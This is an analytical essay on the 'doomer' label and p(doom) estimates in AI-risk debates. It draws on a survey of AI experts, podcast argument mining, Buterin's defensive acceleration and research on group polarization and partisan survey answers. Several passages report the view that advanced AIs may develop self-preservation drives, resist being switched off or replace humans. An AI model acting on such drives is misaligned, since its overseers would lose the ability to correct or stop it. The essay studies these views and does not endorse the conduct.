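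The word "doomer" covers at least three beliefs: that extinction is plausible enough to be worth preventing, that it is probable, and that it is inevitable. People often mean the last when they talk about climate "doomers", but it is rare among people worried about AI. Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed names based on a person's stated probability instead, but they did not catch on. Someone at 2–20% would be "AGI-wary", someone at 20–80% "AGI-alarmed" and anyone higher "AGI-grim".

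#### The case for asking anyway

Liron Shapira asks guests on his show *Doom Debates* for their p(doom). He concedes that if nearly everybody answered between 10% and 90%, arguing over 30% or 70% would be a waste of time. But more than a third of his guests either give figures outside that range, such as 0.1%, or dispute whether the question has a meaningful answer. He estimates that asking yields about one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

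His estimate is about right. If a share q of guests falls outside the range, learning which side of the line a guest is on yields on average

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

bits. For q = 1/3 this is 0.92. If only one guest in twenty fell outside, it would be 0.29, and the question would usually tell Shapira what he already expected. His guests are not a random sample, since a debate show needs people who disagree with the host, but for choosing what to argue about, his own guests are the relevant group.

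Shapira thinks this bit matters because policy views often follow from it. When Max Tegmark debated Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, Shapira found their positions much clearer once Tegmark had given a p(doom) above 90% and Ball one below 0.1%. Another defence of stating a number is that vague words conceal how worried people are. A climate scientist and an AI researcher may both call a risk "high" but mean different probabilities, and some safety researchers seem cheerful but, when asked for a figure, give one that shows they expect everyone to die.

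These are good reasons to ask, but they don't refute King. One bit of information is also enough for a listener to sort people into two camps. Shapira himself calls values like 0.1% crazy, which is a judgment about the guest as well as about AI.

### Does the number work as a badge?

Listeners who treated p(doom) only as a forecast would ask whether it was accurate. If it is also a badge of membership, we would expect them to use it to guess the speaker's policies and allies, even when it gives them no grounds to do so. We would also expect both camps to be hostile to people with moderate numbers, and people to call others doomers or accelerationists without checking their numbers.

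A listener can sometimes reasonably guess a person's policy views from their p(doom). By the lives-lost calculation, a person with a high p(doom) has more reason to favour delay, and Tegmark and Ball fit that pattern. But some people give a low p(doom) because they assume humanity will slow down before AI becomes dangerous, and a listener could easily mistake that figure for opposition to slowing down.

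People's guesses about who is allied with whom go even further beyond the evidence. openparliament.ca's *On effective accelerationism, would you say yes or no?* records a questioner in a Canadian parliamentary committee who described self-regulation by industry as the "mantra" of Andreessen and LeCun. The two men agree about extinction but disagree about abandoning dangerous technologies. During the OpenAI crisis, Jezos inferred a plot from the directors' associations, without relying on anyone's p(doom).

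The prediction about hostility has the least support. The heads of the AI companies were attacked from several directions in September 2026. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports Coxon's charge against Anthropic and OpenAI, and Trump's charge that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the danger. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objected that talk of apocalypse or redemption draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons. But Coxon was criticising the companies' actions, and nobody in these exchanges attacked a moderate probability. The evidence that worried people are hostile to low numbers is mostly Shapira's remark and a half-remembered Twitter joke that effective altruists would exclude anyone whose p(doom) was too low from their "cuddle pile". A proper check would compare how each camp treats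 people who have similar jobs and policies but different numbers.

There is much better evidence that people apply the labels without regard to the number. Lichtenberg named Elon Musk as the leader of the doomers in 2023. Musk later put the chance of "annihilation" at 20%, according to TIME's *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders*. That is far below Yudkowsky's figure. Musk's alliances did not follow the camps either. Lichtenberg also quotes David Sacks, a Musk ally who wanted OpenAI to give Musk shares, and presents him as tired of doomers.

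Altman's label changed more than his stated view of the danger. In 2015 he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and in May 2023 he signed the extinction statement. Six months later, City A.M.'s *Inside the techno-optimist cult influencing OpenAI’s Sam Altman* linked him to e/acc, partly because of a 2022 tweet praising techno-optimism. In September 2026 Hong placed him and Amodei at the centre of "AI doomerism". By then, his position on the speed of AI development and the people he was arguing against had changed most.

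Journalists had by then begun to group people by company. In August 2025, Fortune (2025) listed "the Nvidia camp and the Anthropic camp" beside the doomers and the optimists. In September 2026, Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) opened its guide to the dispute by contrasting Amodei with Huang. Huang accused the people giving the warnings of "ulterior reasons" but also called AI safety "paramount" (Hong, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*). Nvidia released software for containing rogue AI agents that same month.

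Huang said that the industry should go "as fast as we can, but not faster than we should". Altman said that AI development should be "slower than it otherwise could be", but that pacing it did not mean stopping, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). They disagreed about whether the industry was already going too fast, and either could have held his position with a p(doom) of 5%.

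## Were there really two camps?

The word "doomer" came to cover people with estimates as far apart as Musk's and Yudkowsky's, but many journalists still described the dispute as one between two camps. Three different claims can lie behind that description:

- Opinions about AI fall into two clusters, with few people in between.
- Most people sit at the extremes.
- People believe the other side is more extreme than it is, an error known as false polarization.

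Clustered opinions, extreme opinions and false polarization can each occur without the others. If half of all researchers put p(doom) at 4% and the other half at 8%, their opinions would form two clusters, but neither would be extreme. If everyone said 5% but believed that everyone else said either 0% or 100%, there would be false polarization without clusters or extremes.

Psychologists measure the error by comparing two gaps:

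false polarization = perceived gap between the sides − actual gap between the sides

In November 2018 More in Common, a nonprofit that studies political division, surveyed about 2,100 Americans. On average, Democrats and Republicans thought 55% of the other party held extreme views, when the true figure was about 30%. Democrats guessed that only about half of Republicans thought properly controlled immigration could be good for America, but 85% did. People who followed the news most of the time were off by almost three times as much as people who followed it only now and then. People who follow a dispute closely are evidently not always good judges of what their opponents think, though the news may not have caused the errors.

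### Field's survey of AI experts

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for clusters among people who work on AI. He emailed a survey to 1,090 people, and 111 responded. Most of those he emailed had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme in Cambridge that also funded the study. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

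Field concluded that experts hold one of two outlooks. Those who see AI as a "controllable tool" think future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Those who see it as an "uncontrollable agent" expect advanced AIs to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. The outlooks were associated with views on how soon AGI should be built. Respondents who wanted it soon rated the off-switch statement 3.4 on average, while those who never wanted it built rated it 1.8.

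The table gives average scores for seven of the nine statements.

| Statement | Agree | Everyone | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 2.98 | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 3.06 | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 3.13 | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
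| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 2.76 | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.39 | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.17 | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.92 | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

#### Correlated answers are not separate groups

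Field found his two outlooks by checking which answers went together, and he counted two answers as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25. That is a low bar, because at 0.25 one answer accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. Even a strong correlation would not show that there are two kinds of people. Tall people tend to weigh more than short people, but most people are of medium height and weight. To find two camps, Field would have had to show that respondents fell into two clusters with a gap between them, and he didn't test for that.

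Many respondents must have held parts of both outlooks. Of those surveyed, 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the paper's opening summary gives 78%), and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated. Those figures add up to 120%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since a person can think that Yudkowsky exaggerates and still want her colleagues to take the danger seriously.

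#### Few respondents were at the extremes

The first three averages for everyone are within 0.13 of the midpoint, 3. A group split evenly between 1 and 5 would also average 3, but its standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers spread, would be 2. For these statements it was 1.31, 1.07 and 1.19, so the answers were not split that way.

These figures also put a ceiling on the number of extreme answers. An answer of 1 or 5 is two points from the midpoint, so its squared distance is 4. If s is the share of people who gave such answers, then

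4s ≤ (standard deviation)² + (average − 3)²

At most 43% of respondents chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" for the statement that AGI is too far away, 29% for the one about tools and 36% for the one about overstated risks. Most respondents therefore chose "agree", "disagree" or the neutral answer. They could still belong to two moderate groups, one around 2 and the other around 4 on the five-point scale, but the published figures don't show whether they do.

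The clearest division was between safety researchers and everybody else. Academics and industry respondents differed by no more than half a point on any statement. But the safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one seventh (1.57 is 11/7, for example), which suggests that only seven of them responded. On self-preservation drives, which are central to the "agent" outlook, even the safety researchers were close to the rest. Industry respondents were the least likely to think that safety work wastes time, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people who build AI see safety researchers as decels.

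#### Familiarity with the arguments

Field also asked how well respondents knew safety researchers' terms, including instrumental convergence, Bengio's point that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to stay switched on. Field writes in his summary that only 21% had heard of the term, but his detailed results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name.

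Of the respondents who knew the term, 29% said that future AIs will be mere tools, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not having read the arguments. That may be right, but worry could equally lead people to read about the subject, and familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in whether people thought the risks overstated. Half of the respondents expected AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation, so many of them accepted something like the idea without knowing the term.

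Field then gave each respondent one of four articles, three of them warnings about technology and the fourth an ordinary news story about AI. None reliably changed people's minds, which he takes as a sign that their worldviews are robust. However, only 87 people reached the last third of the survey, or about 22 per article, so he could have detected only a large effect.

About 90% of the people he invited did not respond, and those already interested in AI safety may have been more willing to take part. The AI Impacts surveys reached thousands of researchers but mainly collected their forecasts, not the beliefs behind them.

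### What the two sides argue about

The sides look more distinct on podcasts. Koçak and colleagues, who compared LeCun with Yampolskiy, applied the same method to 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. Two language models separately broke each guest's argument into a conclusion and its premises, and a third combined the results. The models labeled each premise as a definition, a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes or a value judgment. About three-quarters of the arguments relied on premises the speaker left unsaid, which the models supplied. Two human reviewers checked 200 of these chains of reasoning and had no reservations about 196.

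Next, the models compare each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one and list the premises that can't both be true. They then look for the root disagreements, the ones that would remain if the others were settled. LeCun and Yampolskiy disagreed on seven points, but four would disappear if they agreed on whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace.

Of the root disagreements over existential risk, 40% were over causal claims, 26% over forecasts, 19% over current facts and only 11% over values. Guests on opposite sides mostly wanted the same outcome but disagreed about how advanced AI would behave. Optimists tended to treat AI as something people design, while pessimists tended to treat it as something whose abilities emerge unpredictably. This resembles Field's distinction between a tool and an agent.

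Koçak and colleagues also found few neutral conclusions about existential risk: 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The neutral share was 8%, compared with 15% for AI's effect on jobs and 34% for its effect on human relationships. This is better evidence for two clusters than anything in Field's survey, but the labels apply to conclusions rather than people, and some guests reached both an optimistic and a pessimistic conclusion. The labels also show which way a guest leaned but not how far, so estimates of 1% and 0.0001% could both count as optimistic. Podcast hosts also have reason to invite guests with definite views.

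The models also found more than 30 distinct causal arguments on each side. Only 12 speakers made the pessimists' main argument, that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans.

#### Interviews and news coverage

In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) used 371,312 newspaper articles, 1.4 million tweets and 57 interviews to study how people make sense of AI. The interviews were with 44 AI professionals, 13 of whom were interviewed in both 2021 and 2023. They describe three debates: whether to build AI from rules or let it learn from data, whether it is a tool or something more like a coworker, and whether to slow it down or speed it up. Interviewees who discussed the morality of AI tended to stress either its benefits or its risks, but not both.

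That supports the picture of two camps on speed, but people's positions in one debate did not determine their positions in another. An interviewee called Raymond saw advanced AI as a mind and thought that trying to enslave something more powerful than ourselves would go badly. He also hoped it might pull humanity out of a "downward spiral", and he wanted it to be able to refuse harmful orders. Ryan, a researcher at a leading AI company, thought even superintelligent systems would probably have no overarching goal. Neither fits Field's two outlooks, because Raymond was hopeful about an agent and Ryan expected powerful systems that weren't agents.

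Anthis and colleagues cite a study by Gilardi and colleagues, who proposed that AI news follows four narratives: existential risk, effective accelerationism, immediate risks to society, and a balance of risks. Only the first two match the camps of 2023. The third is closer to the critics, such as Gebru and Bender, who opposed both camps.

Anthis and colleagues also explain how a complicated view can end up supporting the other side. If someone warns that superintelligence is coming and governments must therefore regulate it, listeners may remember only the first part, and the warning may encourage investors to hurry. Altman has credited even Yudkowsky with a critical role in the decision to start OpenAI.

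#### Many questions, many combinations

Bristow and colleagues criticize a different division, between people who work on AI's present harms and people who work on preventing a future catastrophe, but their argument applies to doomers and accelerationists too. They list nine issues that divide people, including whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether open models are dangerous, and whether anybody can change the course of a technology. Even if each issue had only two answers, there would be 512 combinations of views.

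Two camps form when people's answers to different questions become correlated, which political scientists call ideological sorting. Bristow and colleagues worry about sorting because it leaves fewer "surprising validators", people whose agreement with an opponent carries weight because it is unexpected. They give the example of researchers worried about AI risk who urge their own side to stop talking about p(doom).

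### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin of Ethereum wrote the best-known attempt at a position outside both camps. Ten days after OpenAI's board fired Altman, he published "My techno-optimism", a 10,000-word essay that Fortune (2023) described as a response to Andreessen's manifesto.

Buterin explained his position to 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, with three versions of a cartoon. In the accelerationist's version, a bear is chasing a man along a single road to a bright castle, so he should run. In the pessimist's version, there is no bear and the road leads to a dark castle, so he should stop. In Buterin's version, there is a bear but the road ahead forks towards both castles, so the man has to keep moving and choose which way to go.

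He agrees with Andreessen about a great deal. He thinks that even a decade's delay to technology in general would be extremely harmful, and that American regulators are far too slow to approve new drugs. But he doesn't trust markets to set the direction of technology. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it, and solar panels became cheap after decades of deliberate effort. Andreessen's "techno-capital machine" would not have achieved either by itself.

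Buterin also makes an exception for AI. He thinks people who compare it with the printing press or the telephone overlook the possibility that it is a new kind of mind, which could replace humans as the dominant species. Like Bengio, he worries about instrumental convergence, and he thinks a superintelligence that turned on humanity might leave no survivors.

His proposal is d/acc, short for defensive acceleration, though he says the "d" can also stand for decentralised, democratic or differential. People should speed up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack. He sorts these into four kinds:

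- Physical infrastructure that keeps working in a disaster, such as local supplies and satellite internet.
- Protection against disease, including cleaner indoor air, early detection and vaccines that people can give themselves.
- Computer security, where everyone can agree who the attacker is.
- Tools for judging information, where people often can't agree on that. He likes Community Notes, the system on X that shows a correction only when users who usually disagree both find it helpful.

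The emphasis on defence comes from a second fear, that governments or companies will use AI to gain permanent control over everyone else. Buterin ran nine online polls asking his followers whether they would rather have one group monopolise advanced AI for ten years or have everyone wait ten years for it. He varied the platform and the monopolist, and delay won every time. His followers aren't a random sample, and many of them use cryptocurrency because they distrust central authority. Still, the result points to a position that the two-camp picture leaves out, which is wanting AI to slow down while also opposing giving any institution the power to control it.

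#### Where defence may not be enough

Buterin admits that some technologies are hard to classify. Software that finds security flaws, for example, helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them. A more serious problem is that defence works by giving people time to respond. He observes that one generation of technology often solves the problems of the last, but that depends on people surviving the first failure, and LeCun and Yampolskiy disagreed about whether they would.

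Buterin accepts that his four kinds of defence do not solve the problem of superintelligence, and he does not expect competition among many AIs to keep any one of them in check. Ethereum's developers wanted several competing programs to run the network, but the leading program's share fell from above 70% to below 45% only because people worked to reduce it. He would prefer people to merge with AI, first through devices that connect brains to computers and eventually, perhaps, by running human minds on machines. Many doomers and accelerationists would find this merger harder to accept than defences such as vaccines and clean air.

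#### A p(doom) of about 10%

In 2023 Buterin put the probability of an outcome such as extinction at around 10%. In 2024 he lowered it to 8% or 9%, partly because AI progress seemed to have slowed over the past year. Progress has since sped up, so that reason no longer holds. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours and had a similar estimate, called 10% "almost a maximally inconvenient probability". Wiblin would favour speeding up at 1 in 10,000 and a drastic change of course at 1 in 2, but he found it unclear what to do in between.

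Under the illustrative numbers in the lives-lost calculation, a 10% risk is high enough to justify a one-year pause but too low to justify a ten-year pause that makes AI no safer than the one-year pause would. Neither "doomer" nor "accelerationist" describes someone who holds both views well.

Both sides praised Buterin's essay. Wiblin thought it might be the only thing that both Andreessen and AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes, an account that posts warnings about extinction, had ever shared approvingly. Buterin said this was because he had taken seriously both sides' worst fears, extinction and a totalitarian world government. The start-up investor Entrepreneur First later created a programme for companies that build defensive technology. The essay would probably have been received less well if every reader had belonged firmly to one of two hostile camps, because Buterin argued that both were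 partly wrong.

### The maps of September 2026

Journalists at first described more than two camps. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023), published nine days after the pause letter, described "various factions" in the technology industry. In June 2023, Fortune (2023) described "at least three extremes": people warning of doomsday, Andreessen, and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal and a firm critic of the technology. That September, *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) also divided the debate into three. The simpler two-camp account became much more common with the OpenAI crisis in November.

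After Coxon's resignation in September 2026, news organisations published new guides to the camps. The news agency AFP's guide, published by eNCA on 15 September, lists doomers, accelerationists and a "cautious middle". It counts Amodei as a doomer and Huang as an accelerationist. It places OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon in the middle because of their public behaviour, comparing them to any large corporation that wants to avoid the wrong side of a political fight. A company could behave this way whatever its employees' p(doom).

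NPR's guide, *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), appeared eleven days later. It rejects the idea of "a clash between two opposing sides" and describes a range of competing voices and ideologies. The picture at the top shows Amodei and Hinton, whom AFP calls doomers, and Sacks, whom AFP calls an accelerationist. It also shows three people AFP leaves out: Gebru, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, and Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist. Sacks and Bannon both worked for Trump, so it would be hard to explain why NPR included both if the debate ran along a single line from doomers to accelerationists with the White House at one end.

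The guides differ partly because they have different purposes. AFP's map works well for the question of whether to slow AI down, because anyone can answer yes, no or not yet, but it works badly for questions about who should control AI or whose harms matter most.

#### What is left of the two-camp picture

The evidence supports a weak version of the claim that views on AI risk cluster. People who think of AI as a tool tend to worry less than people who expect it to act as an agent, and they tend to want faster development. Podcast guests also divide sharply over existential risk. But nobody has shown a gap between two groups of experts, and in Field's survey most answers were not extreme, even on the most divisive statements.

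False polarization, where people overestimate how far apart the two sides are, would explain why the camps seem further apart than this. Field, Koçak and Anthis didn't measure it, because none of them asked people what they thought their opponents believed. When Field asked respondents for the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk, one named the idea that AGI would develop consciousness and try to eliminate humans "like many movies". Few safety researchers base their case on consciousness. Another respondent complained that people assume the warnings are only about language models. Both comments suggest that people were arguing against a cruder position than their opponents held, but two comments can't show how common that was.

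The two-camp picture describes political fights better than it describes opinions. A legislator can vote only for or against a bill, so people with many different views have to line up on two sides. They don't line up in the same way each time. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, notes that Bannon and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren ended up on the same side of one AI bill, although they agree about little else. (Justen works for a journalism centre funded by Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which is itself a major player in the dispute.)

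The picture of two camps may also be self-fulfilling, which Bristow and colleagues warn is a risk with binary stereotypes. A researcher with a p(doom) of 10% who hears that there are only two camps may start to defend the one that attacks her less, and then adopt its views on open models, regulation and China.

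## How could belonging to a camp change the number a person states?

Suppose an AI researcher puts p(doom) at 10%, joins a circle of doomers, and a year later says 25%. She may now believe 25%, or she may still believe 10% but say 25% because her new friends would think less of her for giving the lower figure. The circle could also start to sound more alarmed without anyone changing what they think or say, for example if journalists stopped quoting her and began quoting a member who had always said 25%.

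Each case needs a different correction. If her belief has changed, she will give the same answer in private, so a reader has to ask what changed it. If only her stated number has changed, an anonymous survey might recover the 10% she still believes. If nobody has changed their number, more honesty from the people quoted in newspapers won't help, and somebody has to ask the people who haven't spoken publicly.

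### Measuring a push in odds

Going from 10% to 25% is a rise of 15 percentage points, but points are a poor measure of how hard something has pushed a person. The same push in the other direction would take her to minus 5%. Odds avoid this problem. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

odds = p / (1 − p), and so p = odds / (1 + odds)

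A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Tripling those odds gives 3 to 9, a probability of 25%, and dividing them by three gives 1 to 27, about 3.6%. Odds are useful here because, under Bayes' rule, evidence of a given strength multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, whatever their starting odds.

| Starting p(doom) | Odds divided by three | Odds tripled |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 2.9% |
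| 10% | 3.6% | 25% |
| 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 90% | 75% | 96% |

If people in both camps started at 10%, and joining the doomers tripled their stated odds while joining the accelerationists divided them by three, the doomers' recruits would rise by 15 points and the accelerationists' would fall by about 6. Someone comparing percentages would wrongly conclude that doomers are more easily led. After four such changes, the doomers' recruits would be at 90% and the accelerationists' at about 0.14%.

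### When the belief moves

People who lean the same way tend to hold more extreme views after talking together. Psychologists call this group polarization. Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni published the classic demonstration in 1969. They asked French students to rate, from −3 to +3, how far they agreed with statements about Charles de Gaulle and, in a separate experiment, about Americans. The students then discussed each statement in small groups until they agreed on one answer.

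*Group-Induced Extremization*, by Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude, reports that the students' average opinion of de Gaulle, already favourable, rose from 0.90 to 1.18, while their average opinion of Americans fell from −0.61 to −1.09. The students kept their new positions when they later answered alone, so they had not merely given way to reach agreement. But opinions in these experiments seldom become extreme, even when they move in that direction. Here the shifts covered only 5% and 8% of the scale, and both averages were still closer to neutral than to the end.

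An experiment by David Myers and George Bishop in 1970 looks more like a dispute between two camps. They sorted people by racial attitudes and had the more prejudiced and less prejudiced people talk in separate groups. On a scale from −9 to +9, the more prejudiced groups moved from −1.10 to −3.01 and the less prejudiced groups from 2.94 to 3.41. The gap widened from about 4 points to more than 6. People who answered twice without a discussion in between showed no such change.

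*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) describes an experiment in which 63 Colorado citizens discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in groups. Each group came from either Boulder, a mostly liberal city, or Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. The consistency is impressive, but the study has few independent observations, because members of a group influence one another and each group therefore counts as only one.

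#### Shared arguments or comparison with the group

Psychologists have two main explanations. One is that people who lean the same way mostly know arguments for their own side, but not all the same ones. When they talk, each hears a few new reasons to go further. The other is that people compare themselves with the group. A man who thought he was unusually worried about AI may find that everyone else in the group is just as worried, and raise his estimate to remain more worried than they are. He may even raise it to match a number that the others don't hold, since people often overestimate how extreme a group is.

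The explanations predict different results when two opposed subgroups meet. The gap between them should widen if people mainly want to measure up to their own side, but narrow if people are mainly moved by arguments, because each side then hears reasons it lacked. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments of this kind with 455 undergraduates. The gap narrowed greatly, and the usual polarization also appeared but was small by comparison. The narrowing was weaker on popular topics, perhaps because the students already knew what the other side would say.

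That favours shared arguments, but it didn't end the dispute. Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron held that comparison motivates people to shift their position and that arguments make the shift easier. *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* rejects their criticism and maintains that arguments alone are enough.

A person improves her estimate when she raises her p(doom) in response to a sound new argument. She goes wrong if she hears only one side's arguments or counts the same argument several times. Suppose an argument should double her odds, raising her probability from 10% to 18%. If three friends each word it slightly differently and she treats it as three arguments, her odds rise eightfold and her probability reaches 47%. Repeating her own view may have a similar effect, since Brauer (1995) found that repetition also makes a person's view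 more extreme. This may affect people who give their p(doom) on one podcast after another.

#### A group can move further than its members

A camp's average can become more extreme even if no member does. Lamm and colleagues illustrate this with four people at +5, +2, +1 and −2 on a scale from −5 to +5. If the lone dissenter moves from −2 to 0, the average rises from 1.5 to 2, although nobody has moved further from the middle. Lamm and colleagues think such conversions explain much of the published effect, though they cite one study in which individuals also became more extreme. If the average p(doom) among doomers rose, the cause might be that doubters moved toward the majority view while the most alarmed members stayed where they were.

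Lamm and colleagues list a 1971 reanalysis by Willem Doise in which groups' estimates of likelihood, on a scale from 0% to 100%, also became more extreme after discussion. Of the tasks in these experiments, this is the most similar to stating a p(doom).

Discussion can also push a number one way regardless of where the group began. In *Deliberating About Dollars*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) studied more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 members. When juries set damages in dollars, they systematically awarded more than their median member had favoured beforehand, apparently because arguments for a higher award are more persuasive. When they rated how severe the punishment should be, discussion produced ordinary polarization, raising high ratings and lowering low ones. It is unknown whether arguments for a high p(doom) have a similar advantage in conversation.

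#### Identity and the reading of evidence

The legal scholar Dan Kahan proposed a reason why even careful people might drift towards their group's views. One person's opinion about climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate, but an unwelcome opinion can make her lose friends. She therefore has an incentive to read the evidence in a way that keeps her in good standing, and may do so without noticing. Being good with numbers won't necessarily prevent this, because she can use that skill to find fault with whatever she would prefer not to believe.

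Kahan and three colleagues tested whether politics affects how people read data, in a study of about 1,100 Americans first released in 2013. One version used invented results for a skin cream. A rash improved in 223 people who used the cream and got worse in 75. Among people who didn't use it, the rash improved in 107 and got worse in 21. Only 75% of users improved, compared with 84% of the others, but the cream can look effective because 223 is the biggest number. Numerate people were better at seeing that the users had done worse. When other participants saw the same figures presented as the effect of a handgun ban on crime, numerate people did much better if the right answer suited their politics than if it didn't. Liberals and conservatives disagreed most where their numeracy was highest. If the result carries over to the debate about AI, technical ability doesn't guarantee that the people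 in it are unbiased.

Khanna and Sood (2017) repeated this kind of test but offered some participants a small payment for accuracy. Part of the bias came from unpaid participants who had worked out the correct answer but gave the one their side would like. They also showed little bias in recalling the data.

Another difficulty with Kahan's interpretation is that someone who has good reasons to think handgun bans work will look harder at a table that suggests otherwise, even if she never thinks about her friends. Likewise, someone who puts the risk from AI at 1% and someone who puts it at 90% will read the same worrying test of an AI system differently, whether or not either belongs to a camp.

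Identity may also affect which evidence comes to mind. Sunstein (2005), in *Precautions against What?*, argues that which examples people easily recall depends partly on their predispositions. When asked about AI, a doomer may think of Sydney's strange conversations, while an accelerationist may think of the old panics over electric light and cars.

### When only the report moves

Khanna and Sood found expressive responding, which means giving an answer that shows loyalty to a side instead of the answer one privately believes. The clearest example comes from the 2017 controversy over the size of Donald Trump's inauguration crowd. Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed Americans a picture of that crowd and one of Barack Obama's far larger crowd, and asked which contained more people. *Partisan Bias in Surveys* (Bullock and Lenz, 2019) reports that 15% of Trump voters chose the wrong picture,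 compared with 2% of Clinton voters. The pictures showed the answer, so it is hard to believe that most of the 15% were sincere.

To test whether partisans believe the answers they give, researchers usually pay them for correct ones and see whether the gap between the parties shrinks. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) asked Democrats and Republicans about the economy and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. In their first experiment, a correct answer earned a lottery ticket worth about 17 cents, and the gap fell from 12% of the scale to 5%. In their second, a correct answer earned between 10 cents and a dollar, and the gap fell from 15% to 6%. Paying a full dollar removed 80% of the gap. They concluded that the gulf in factual beliefs "may be more illusory than real".

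#### What the payments changed

Bullock and Lenz explain why the results are hard to interpret. A Republican who says that unemployment rose under Obama, when it fell, may know the truth and be cheering for his party. He may be unsure, search his memory and find only bad news about Obama. Or he may have no idea and sincerely assume that Democrats manage the economy badly. A payment could change his answer in all three cases, either by making honesty more attractive or by making him think harder.

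Ignorance was common. When Bullock and his colleagues offered "don't know" as an option without a reward, people chose it for 15% of their answers. The figure rose to 46% when the researchers paid for correct answers and paid a smaller sum for "don't know". Many of the partisan answers had been guesses. A newcomer to the AI debate who has no p(doom) of her own could likewise repeat her friends' number. She wouldn't be lying, but she might not believe the number strongly either.

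Some people hold partisan beliefs sincerely enough to lose money by acting on them. Bullock and Lenz cite a study of mutual-fund managers who favoured companies run by people of their own party, even though this lowered their returns.

Later experiments disagree about how much of the gap is expressive:

- Peterson and Iyengar (2021), in *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information‐Seeking Behavior*, let people look up information before they answered. Payment reduced the partisan gap by about a third.
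- Matthew Graham reanalysed 44 studies. According to *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias*, the average reduction was about 25%, and it was no larger among strong partisans or educated people. His average includes gentler methods than payment, such as asking people to be honest.
- Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024), in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, used claims that people had never seen and could not easily check. Payment did not remove the bias.

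The most relevant experiment, Rholes and Wabitsch's *When Talk Isn't Cheap* (2026), asked Americans to forecast inflation over the coming year, once before the 2024 presidential election and once after the inauguration. Some received a fixed fee, while others could earn up to $10 if their forecast proved accurate a year later. As the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the average forecast rose from 1.72% to 11.62% among Democrats and fell from 6.02% to −2.12% among Republicans. Paying for accuracy shrank the gap between the parties' forecasts by about 70%. The remaining gap came mainly from people who were pessimistic about the economy or whose party was out of power.

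By contrast, Dolan (2025), in *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*, describes a study from the same transition which suggests that Democrats and Republicans sincerely disagreed about how the economy was doing. The share of cheerleading may therefore depend on the question, and no single percentage from this literature could be used to correct a p(doom).

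Social motives can also make a person state a less extreme number than they believe. A researcher who privately puts the risk at 60% may say 20% to sound reasonable to a minister or an employer. Answers to an anonymous survey would then be more extreme than public statements.

### When nobody moves

Even if everyone is sincere and nobody changes their mind, the public can get a distorted picture because some people are more likely to speak than others. In a group of 1,000 people, 100 might hold extreme views and 900 moderate ones. If 20% of the extreme group and 2% of the moderate group speak publicly, the audience hears 20 extreme people and 18 moderate ones, so people with extreme views make up 53% of the speakers despite being 10% of the group.

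Suppose 10% of a population is extreme, so the odds that a randomly chosen person is extreme are 1 to 9. If extreme people are ten times as likely to speak as moderates, the odds among speakers are 10 to 9. If journalists are also three times as likely to quote an extreme speaker as a moderate one, the odds become 10 to 3, and 77% of the people quoted are extreme. If half of the extreme group are near 0% and half near 100%, readers would see two opposed camps with a smaller group in between, even though 90% of the population is in the middle.

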